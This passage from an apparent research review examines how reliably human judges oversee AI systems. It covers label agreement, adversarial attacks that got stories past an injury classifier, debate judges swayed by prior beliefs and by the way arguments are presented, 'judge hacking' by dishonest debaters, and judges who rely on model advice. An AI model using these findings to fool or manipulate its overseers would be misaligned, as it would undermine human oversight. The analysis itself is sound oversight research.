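| 10% | 0.90 | 32 | 3% |

The last column gives minimum values, since a person who carries out a check badly may still happen to pass a true claim. Even so, a person who gets 90% of checks right is of little use if each check is weak. Breaking a review into smaller checks helps only if each check becomes sufficiently easier to carry out.

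The false-pass bound can come from the structure of the task, as it does in the schedule example, but the execution bound depends on the person. The execution bound has to hold in every round, after any earlier conversation, and for whatever the model has just said. Average accuracy in an experiment can't establish this, because the person may do worse when they are tired or when the model words its answer misleadingly. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations, but language models played both roles, so the simulations did not estimate $c$ for people.

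## Agreement when several people apply the same written rule

Irving's error bound and the execution bound of Zhang and colleagues both depend on how reliably a person carries out a check. A simple way to study this is to give several people the same text and the same written rule, without debaters or assistants, and count how often their verdicts match.

### A rule about injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system that wrote stories in which characters were almost never injured. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, blocked any continuation it scored as describing an injury. The researchers trained the classifier partly on stories that people had written to fool it, whereas relaxed adversarial training doesn't require adversaries to write actual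 text.

The researchers chose injuries because non-experts can easily recognise them, but the rule still needed careful wording. A continuation was injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to begin by the end of the continuation and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. A separate document explained edge cases.

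More than 100 people labelled the stories "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. The classifier learned to treat "Unsure" as injurious. Labellers had to match the staff's answers on ten examples, and staff audited some of their later work. Most training stories (89%) received only one label. Two people labelled each test story, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements.

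The two labellers disagreed on 391 of 100,033 ordinary test stories, or 0.39%. But only 2,447 of the stories were injurious, so there was little to disagree about in most of them. Of the stories that at least one labeller marked as injurious, the two disagreed on between 14% and 16%, depending on how the auditor ruled. Kappa is about 0.92, which is still high.

Disagreement rose to 10.2% on adversarial stories, which contractors had edited until the classifier scored them as safe. (That percentage implies about 3,400 stories, but the published test set has 1,584.) In one, John promises to text Sara about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and the continuation is a text predicting snow. The contractors were trying to fool the classifier, but indirect injuries like this one are also harder for people to judge, so Irving's distinction between natural and induced questions matters even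 for a rule this simple.

The ordinary test set had no "Unsure" option because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company. The researchers then removed the option from the adversarial test set for consistency, and many borderline stories ended up as "Yes". This affects one of their main results, the time contractors with an editing tool needed to fool each classifier, because a story counted only if labellers confirmed the injury. The average was 13 minutes for the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. One researcher rated ten stories per classifier and found that those that fooled the later classifiers tended to be less blatant, so counting only clear injuries might have shown a larger improvement. Clear failures still existed, and after about an hour a researcher got the final system to accept a story in which a character's heart explodes.

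### How label errors limit reliability claims

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that, during training, an oversight process could detect a catastrophe in any new example. They used human labellers as that process, so the reliability they could claim for the classifier depended on the labels.

The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious test stories. The researchers estimated that about 2.2 in 100,000 continuations from the filtered system would be injurious, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.6. They reread the two missed stories and considered neither a clear injury. In one, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean he was hurt, ill or drunk. With a slightly narrower rule, the classifier would have had no recorded failures.

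Label errors could also have hidden failures. The final classifier let through about 74,000 stories that the labellers had called harmless. If one in 10,000 of those labels was wrong, there would be about nine failures instead of two. Double labelling can't rule this out, because nobody reviewed a story that both labellers had wrongly called harmless. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, researchers need labels that are wrong even less often.

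### Doctors and medical criteria

The next two studies used recent language models and criteria that require more judgment. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests medical answers against written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. Doctors marked each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors. Each case was one response judged on one criterion, usually by two doctors.

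The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, kappa works out at only about 0.4.

Few of these disagreements came from some doctors being stricter overall than others. Differences between doctors explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Individual doctors could still be strict about some kinds of cases and lenient about others.

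The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variation, which left 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed this remainder to doctors' reactions to particular cases and to chance. But their statistical model had no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad responses on which the doctors agreed. Disagreement can account for at most about three quarters of it. (For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs disagree. That is about 0.11 here, compared with a remainder of 0.148.)

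### Rules for a chatbot's social behaviour

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Its nine requirements forbid, for example, inventing a personal life or flattering the user. To check the model judge that scored the chatbots, six people in three pairs decided whether responses broke a given requirement, with 30 responses per pair. Overall, partners agreed on 88.9% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.76.

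The pairs' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, but the lowest-scoring pair disagreed on only five responses and the highest-scoring pair on one. Each pair also judged different responses, so the highest-scoring pair may have had the easiest ones. With only 90 responses, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 81% to 94%. The annotators belonged to the authors' own research group, and people who had not discussed the requirements with colleagues might agree less.

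A second study, with 20 new responses for each requirement, found 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.73. Annotators agreed on 95% of responses about whether a chatbot used words such as "we" to imply that it was human. They agreed on 75% about whether it used casual speech "designed to seem more human", which requires a guess about purpose. But agreement was also 95% on whether a chatbot was prolonging the conversation beyond what the user wanted, which sounds just as subjective. With 20 responses per requirement, 95% means one disagreement and 75% means five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

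Exam marking uses more definite rules. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers applied yes-or-no marking criteria to models' answers to Brazilian university entrance exam questions and agreed on 94.5% of 200 decisions.

| What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in ordinary stories | 99.6% | about 0.92 (calculated) |
| Injuries in adversarial stories | 89.8% | not calculated |
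| Exam answers | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Chatbot behaviour, first study | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Chatbot behaviour, second study | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Medical responses | 77.5% | about 0.4 (calculated) |

The studies differ in their judges and in how many hard cases they included, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

### Debate speeches rated without a sharp rule

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reused debate-speech ratings published in 2021. Fifteen people rated each of 631 speeches from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was "a good opening speech to support the topic". The score combined relevance, style, accuracy and strength of argument, so if one annotator gave a speech a 2 and another gave it a 4, both might have followed the instructions correctly, unlike when annotators disagree about whether a character was injured.

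The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. It isn't directly comparable with the kappas in the table. Because pairs of annotators had few speeches in common, the researchers also compared models with the average of all 15 ratings. Averages vary much less than individual ratings, an advantage that an oversight procedure with a single judge doesn't have. If ratings of a speech have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 15 independent ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.26.

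Ratings also need a pass mark before they can serve as verdicts, and judges who agree on which speeches are better can still disagree on which ones pass. One model judge and the human annotators both rated speeches by human experts about 4 on average. For speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, the model judge's average was about 1.5, while the human average was almost two points higher. With a pass mark of 3, the GPT-2 speeches would pass on the average human rating but fail on the model judge's.

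### Vague wording, borderline items and inattention

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in the doctors' disagreement. This suggests that vague wording wasn't the main cause, since vaguer criteria should have produced far more disagreement than others. Value-laden wording made disagreement slightly more likely. However, the comparison can't detect vagueness that all the criteria share, and about 70% of them were classed as value-laden. Rewriting the criteria and having doctors judge the same responses again would be a better test.

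Splitting a judgment into written criteria doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marked students' answers to online research tasks. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but only 5 of 31 in economics. The markers often agreed more about an answer's overall quality than about the individual criteria.

Missing information had a clearer effect on the doctors' agreement. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for questions without these problems. The odds were no higher for questions that medicine has not settled. Apparently, doctors can recognise a good response to an unsettled question but struggle when the response depends on something the patient left out. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation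 in disagreement.

Borderline responses are harder to study because researchers often identify them by the disagreement they cause. The doctors disagreed on 1.9% of cases when the response's average pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% when it was below half. But Borgohain and Mariathas calculated the pass rates from the same verdicts, which makes part of this pattern automatic. When they left each case's own verdicts out of the calculation, response quality still predicted disagreement but explained only 3% of the variation.

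*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers indirect evidence that people often disagree because the text is hard to classify. Thirteen language models classified texts that three people had also labelled. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with one of the people was about 0.89 on clear texts, but 0.66 on texts that divided the labellers. If the people had disagreed only because someone wasn't paying attention, those texts should have been no harder for the models. The drop doesn't show whether the texts were ambiguous or just difficult.

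For *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), people labelled 40 examples in each of four tasks, in two rounds to limit fatigue and loss of focus. Their agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. For the three tasks whose original datasets reported kappa, that kappa was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower than the new alpha. This suggests that most of the disagreement remains under better working conditions, but the original and new figures came from different annotators, examples and statistics.

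Asking the same people to judge some items again later would help to separate the causes of disagreement. A judge who reverses an earlier verdict probably made a mistake or found the item close. If two judges disagree and both repeat their verdicts, they probably read the rule differently. The injury, HealthBench and EUDAIMONIA agreement figures all compare different people, so they don't show which cause is at work.

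### Requiring both judges to accept

When two people disagreed about a training story and no staff member had labelled it, Ziegler and colleagues used the more injurious label. A story with two labels therefore passed only if both people accepted it.

Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 10% of unacceptable answers and wrongly reject 10% of acceptable ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to accept an answer lowers false acceptances to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but it raises false rejections to 19%, because both judges accept an acceptable answer only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. For the injury test set, a third judge settled disagreements instead. This makes both error rates lower than a single judge's if the third judge is equally accurate and independent.

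| Procedure | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% |
| Accept only if both judges accept | 1% | 19% |
| Third judge settles disagreements | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, a single judge would accept 10 bad answers and reject 90 good ones. Requiring two judges to accept each answer would let through one bad answer but reject 171 good ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if accepting a bad answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one. A third judge who settled disagreements between the first two would have to look at 18% of the answers.

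These figures change if errors are concentrated on borderline answers. Suppose 20% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable answers are so close that judges might as well toss a coin, while the rest are obvious. Each judge still has 10% error rates, but requiring both to accept now lowers false acceptance only to 5%, while false rejection rises to 15%. Having a third judge settle disagreements would leave both rates at 10%, because that judge would be tossing a coin too.

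## Debate judged by people with prior beliefs

Errors that come from a judge's prior beliefs are easier to predict than errors that come from guessing about a borderline story. A judge who thinks supersonic passenger planes never flew will probably misjudge several questions about aviation history, and other people with the same belief will tend to make the same mistakes. Michael and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking about stories their judges had not read. But Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured the effect of such judgment on debate.

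### Mainstream and sceptical judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges according to their views on COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks do. Experts had previously checked the claims against journal articles, which provided the answer key.

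GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played the debaters and the consultants and could cite reference sources. Judges first said whether they thought the claim was true and how confident they were. After three rounds of argument, in which they could ask questions, they gave a final verdict. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
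|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate made mainstream and sceptical judges more accurate by about seven percentage points each. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures compare debate with consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Among sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

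Rahman and colleagues also reported the consultancy results separately for consultants who argued for the right and the wrong answer. Their figures imply these error rates:

| Judges in consultancy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 71% | 14% |
| Sceptical | 53% | 18% |
| All | 63% | 16% |

Mainstream judges believed 71% of the consultants who were wrong, compared with 40% in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies. Many of these mainstream judges had started with the right answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 61% of the time and sceptical judges 39% of the time. Perhaps people who distrust public health advice also distrust a chatbot that sounds authoritative, but the experiment didn't test this.

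Mainstream judges went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Debate was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. Judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident corrected themselves in only a third of debates, compared with 42% of consultancies, although that difference could easily be chance.

Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, though still not well. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session became 20 points more confident on a 100-point scale in consultancy, and about 10 points more confident in debate. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges' ratings were only slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy.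 Judges in both set-ups were most overconfident when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

After debate, the two groups were about equally accurate, so a judge's general view of COVID-19 would barely have helped predict whether the judge would be right. The groups could still have made different mistakes. For example, sceptical judges might wrongly reject claims that favour masks, while mainstream judges wrongly accept exaggerated ones. These systematic errors in opposite directions would not be visible in the groups' average accuracy.

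Distinguishing shared error from scatter would require many verdicts on each claim. The 448 debates covered 121 claims, an average of fewer than two verdicts per claim from each group. The 30% of verdicts that were wrong after debate could therefore be mostly shared error, mostly scatter, or a mixture. Each judge also took part in several sessions, so one person's habits could affect many verdicts.

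### Beliefs that lead to a particular wrong answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote questions for which a false general belief would point to a particular wrong answer. One such belief was that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. On a question about American policy in the 1970s, it would point to the wrong answer that the United States funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. The correct answer was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market.

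There were ten topics with ten such questions each. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about the topic, then answered the specific question and rated their confidence. After a debate or consultancy they answered again. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, played the debaters and consultants. Each participant took part in only one session, and the researchers analysed 507 people across five experiments. These are the results for single judges who answered the same question before and after:

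| Set-up and general belief | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The starting accuracy was 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, removing some responses at random where necessary. Those with a false belief were usually drawn to the wrong answer and chose correctly only 20% of the time. The others would have had to be right about 79% of the time to bring the overall accuracy up to 50%. They were right only 62% of the time because someone can know, for example, that supersonic planes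 existed without knowing anything about American policy towards them.

Chance probably lowered the starting point too. The consultancy group and a second debate group both began at about 51%. Fewer people in the consultancy group held the false belief, and those who did were more often right about the specific question.

A low starting point also makes improvement easier, since people who guessed again would drift back towards 50%. How people changed their answers is better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 54 debate judges who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four (11%) of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, 41% of the initially wrong judges changed their answers, but so did 44% of the initially right ones. Consultancy therefore changed many answers without making judges more accurate on average. It also raised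 their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, whereas debate raised it from 58 to 68.

Even after debate, 39 of the 92 judges were wrong. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy is also uncertain, with an interval of about −6 to +24 points. The experiment provides good evidence that judges' answers improved during the debates, but much weaker evidence that their final answers were better than chance.

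Keeping only confident verdicts helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues pooled the people from this debate experiment with those who later discussed their answers in groups. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the total. An overseer who relied on these verdicts would still be wrong on a quarter of them and would need another way to decide most questions.

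Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no subject experts checked the finished questions. One general statement marked as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

The false general beliefs produced clearly predictable error. Before the debate, accuracy differed by 42 percentage points between people with true and false beliefs. Afterwards, the gap was 26 points, and people with the false belief gave 25 of the 39 wrong verdicts. Debate seems to have reduced the shared error without removing it, although neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

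In another experiment, the judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the new question too. Their accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. This fits with corrections carrying over, but again the final accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

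General beliefs predicted errors much better in Carro and colleagues' experiment than in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, probably because of how the researchers chose the questions. Rahman and colleagues took claims from an existing collection, and a true claim could contradict either group's expectations. Carro and colleagues wrote each wrong answer to fit the false belief. Debaters trained to win would have a reason to look for questions like Carro and colleagues'. This is the difference Irving described between natural and induced questions. Judges could therefore be much more accurate on an ordinary set of claims than on the questions such debaters would choose.

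The model judges in the same study responded differently from people. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards, while people who held the false belief improved from 20% to 44%. The researchers also told the model to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, and it may have had trouble reconciling the two instructions. Still, a model can reproduce a person's initial belief without reproducing how that person responds to a debate. This is a reason for caution about safety arguments that rely on a model judge to imitate human verdicts, as the safety case of Buhl and colleagues does.

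### The same evidence presented differently

Judges can also make the same errors without holding the same beliefs. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an argument's presentation affects the verdict. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Judges who had not read the story decided who was guilty from the debate alone.

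The researchers created altered versions of the debates in which one side presented its case differently. They tested four types of change, applying each to the side accusing the culprit in some versions and to the opposing side in others. The story's evidence stayed the same, although the altered side did not always use the same amount of it. There were 64 altered debates and four unaltered ones. The analysis included 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

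The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly between the suspects, about 59% would choose the one the altered side accused. Overall accuracy would not show this effect, because the changes helped the correct side in half of the altered debates and the wrong side in the other half.

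The estimates for the four types of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and chance could easily explain the differences between them. The study therefore supports an overall effect of presentation but can't show which changes caused it.

Liu and colleagues also tested each altered debate on six model judges before any participants saw it. They kept a version only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed in the opposite direction, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of changes that had already worked on at least one model, and an arbitrary change might have a smaller effect. Training could select changes in a similar way, since it rewards whatever wins debates. But the researchers told the models how to argue, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would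 learn these methods by themselves.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story was run in only one order, with the correct side opening in two stories and the wrong side in the other two. The difference could therefore arise because the stories where the wrong side opened were harder. Researchers could separate these explanations by running each story in both orders.

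An influence that pushes many judges in the same direction causes systematic error, but it explains only part of the mistakes in this experiment, where overall accuracy was roughly 52%. The choice of suspects may have added to the shared error, because the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had most often thought guilty. They planned for only about five people to judge each altered debate, which is too few to show how much of the remaining error was random variation between judges.

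### Voting, discussion and juries

If judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should help. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that a jury of varied people may reduce the risk. A debater who exploits one juror's belief might then fail to persuade the others, but a jury would not help against a mistake that most of its members share.

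Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining verdicts. They simulated voting by sorting 216 people from the single-judge debates described above and from two discussion experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They used the verdicts people had given before any discussion to calculate how each group would have voted, either with equal votes or with more weight for confident members.

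In one of the discussion experiments, participants talked about the debate in live chat groups of two to four people for three to ten minutes. In the other, each person exchanged arguments with two model judges, one on each side. Participants in both experiments then answered again individually.

| Method | Accuracy before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
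| Votes weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two model judges (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% was, along with the equal-vote result, the largest in the human experiments, but most of it came from the debate. Both figures are for group votes, the first before the debate and the second after. We can estimate what voting added by comparing the groups' accuracy after the debate with that of individuals who had read the same debates. Of the 324 people from whom the researchers formed the groups, 59% were right immediately after the debate, so voting added around four points with equal votes and seven with weighted votes. The advantage of weighting came from only two of the 72 groups.

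Equal voting was about as accurate as it would be if the three members' errors were independent (63%), but voting helped only the groups in which most members held a true general belief. Among individuals with a true belief, 70% were right after the debate, while groups with a majority of such people reached 86% with weighted votes. Individuals with a false belief were right 44% of the time, as were groups in which they were the majority.

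This pattern roughly follows the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that members of a group err independently. As *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) explains, the majority of a growing group becomes almost certain to be right if each member is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. Adding more people with the same false belief could therefore make a panel worse.

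Variety helps only if most members of a panel are free of the relevant error. The researchers balanced the groups in this experiment so that half had a majority with the false belief. If only one person in five held the belief, about 10% of randomly selected three-person panels would have such a majority. Organisers could balance a panel for a known bias by asking candidates about their beliefs, but they have no comparable method for a bias they don't know about. The experiment didn't compare deliberately varied human panels with like-minded ones, so it provides only indirect evidence for the jury proposal.

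Discussion among people made no difference to accuracy. Only 13 of the 127 participants changed their answers, six from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71. The gain from discussion with the model judges was also too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers compared uniform and varied panels of model judges. The uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true belief and some the false one. In panels of three, a judge who alone chose the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone chose the wrong answer. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. The researchers suggested that wrong answers might be more persuasive in such panels, but the difference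 was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

In varied panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often than correct ones (27.8% versus 11.1% of the time in panels of seven). Discussion also raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly reduced the accuracy of uniform panels. These results favour varied juries, but the judges on varied panels had both different underlying models and different personal backgrounds, so either could have made the difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether people on like-minded panels would behave like copies of one model.

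Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges reached only 89.61%, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes.

Human jurors with different beliefs could also make the same errors if they all read the same persuasive argument. Suppose changing how one side is presented raises each juror's chance of choosing that side from 50% to 58.6%, the average shift that Liu and colleagues found. If three jurors vote and their other errors are independent, the majority will choose that side about 63% of the time, so the vote would increase its advantage.

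A jury might still benefit from members who notice what the debater is doing. In the detective experiment, people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But only 30% identified it, and they were asked to identify it after giving their verdicts, so some may just have found fault with the side they had already rejected. Those who noticed would also have to convince the other jurors, and the discussions run by Carro and colleagues changed very few minds.

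## Judges helped by critiques or a model's advice

Advice from a model can change many more verdicts than the discussions that Carro and colleagues ran, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

Suppose a judge is about to accept that the captain turned back because her ship was short of fuel. A critique that quotes the scene where she recognises the recording gives the judge a good reason to reject that answer. But if the model endorses the fuel answer, a judge who knows that the model is usually right may accept it without new evidence. Help can also change how strict the judge is. A model that finds fault with every answer may lead the judge to reject more answers, both good and bad, and a model that approves of nearly everything may have the opposite effect.

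In signal detection terms, pointing out real flaws increases a judge's sensitivity, while general suspicion or reassurance moves the judge's threshold for acceptance. Overall accuracy can hide these effects, because simply copying a usually correct adviser also raises a judge's score.

### Early experiments with critiques and conversation

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries that answered a question about a text. People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques from a language model. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. But a count of flaws doesn't show whether the critiques would also have led people to reject adequate summaries more often, or whether people would have agreed on which summaries to reject.

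In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code containing either natural mistakes or bugs that people had inserted. On code with natural mistakes, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a judge to reject good code. Human reviewers working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

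Evaluators in that study agreed more about whether a critique mentioned one specified bug than about which critique was better overall. The overall comparison is broader because it requires them to weigh a critique's thoroughness against any problems it invented. An overseer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a program can't check for a specified bug, so the higher agreement may not carry over to finding unknown bugs.

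In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people talk to an unreliable model before answering multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that the participants did not have time to read in full. On both sets, people with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. The participants chose between answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, so the accuracy figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

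Bowman and colleagues suggested that questioning the model closely had contributed to this result. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for MMLU: people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 65% of all questions, including 65% of those the person doesn't know. This strategy scores 30% + 0.7 × 65%, or about 76%, which beats the model even if the person never finds a mistake in its reasoning. The strategy no longer beats the model once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

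In the 399 MMLU conversations, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY, where participants had little knowledge of their own. People may have talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that conversation misled them, but it makes close questioning a less convincing explanation for the gain on MMLU.

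### An adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In consultancy with an assigned answer, by contrast, trusting the expert is no better than guessing at random.

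In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to GPT-3.5 about them, and answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All participants before the conversation | 55% |
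| After the conversation, without the arguments | 69% |
| After the conversation, with the arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The conversation helped people, but they would have done at least as well by always choosing the model's original answer. Only those who hadn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the model, but the difference between them and those who had could be due to chance. Telling half of the participants about a possible bonus for good questioning strategies made no difference.

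Each participant saw one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, for a total of 192 cases. Participants answered 72 of these correctly (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. For an overseer whose main job is to catch mistakes, the 38% matters more than the overall accuracy.

Arguments for both answers did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. This result is exploratory, because the researchers had not planned the test in advance. It is compatible with the lack of an overall advantage, since only a quarter of the questions were of this kind and even a gain of 16 percentage points on them would raise total accuracy by just four points.

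The arguments also made participants less confident in the model. A person who started at 50% would have ended at about 74% confidence in its answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them. However, the planned test showed no clear evidence that the arguments helped people adjust their confidence more selectively according to whether the model was right, so part of the effect may have been general scepticism. Because the model was right on three quarters of the questions, that scepticism led to worse Brier scores in the group that read the arguments (0.376 compared with 0.329).

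The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people overcame the model's original mistake. In 20, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person could succeed by following it. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions would be less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

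### Research guided by the same model

The second study gave its judges, 106 freelancers, more time and access to the internet. Each assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. The model was right on 36 and wrong on 12. The freelancers were in two groups. Both researched the answers online, and one also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, so the suggestions gave no advantage. They may have done some harm, because the group with suggestions moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, while both groups moved equally far towards it when it was wrong. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

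On average, participants roughly tripled the odds they gave to the correct answer between their first and last estimates. But research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Finding evidence against those answers would often have required specialist knowledge.

In the experiment's first wave, people with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without them (72% compared with 74%). In the second, each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, and the disadvantage disappeared. The bonus may not have been the reason, because Recchia and colleagues had also changed the instructions and the second wave was smaller. Even with the bonus, research still raised confidence in wrong answers.

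Another ten people did the research without the model's advice and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and was not part of the random assignment, but its average doesn't suggest that GPT-4's answers made people more accurate than online research alone.

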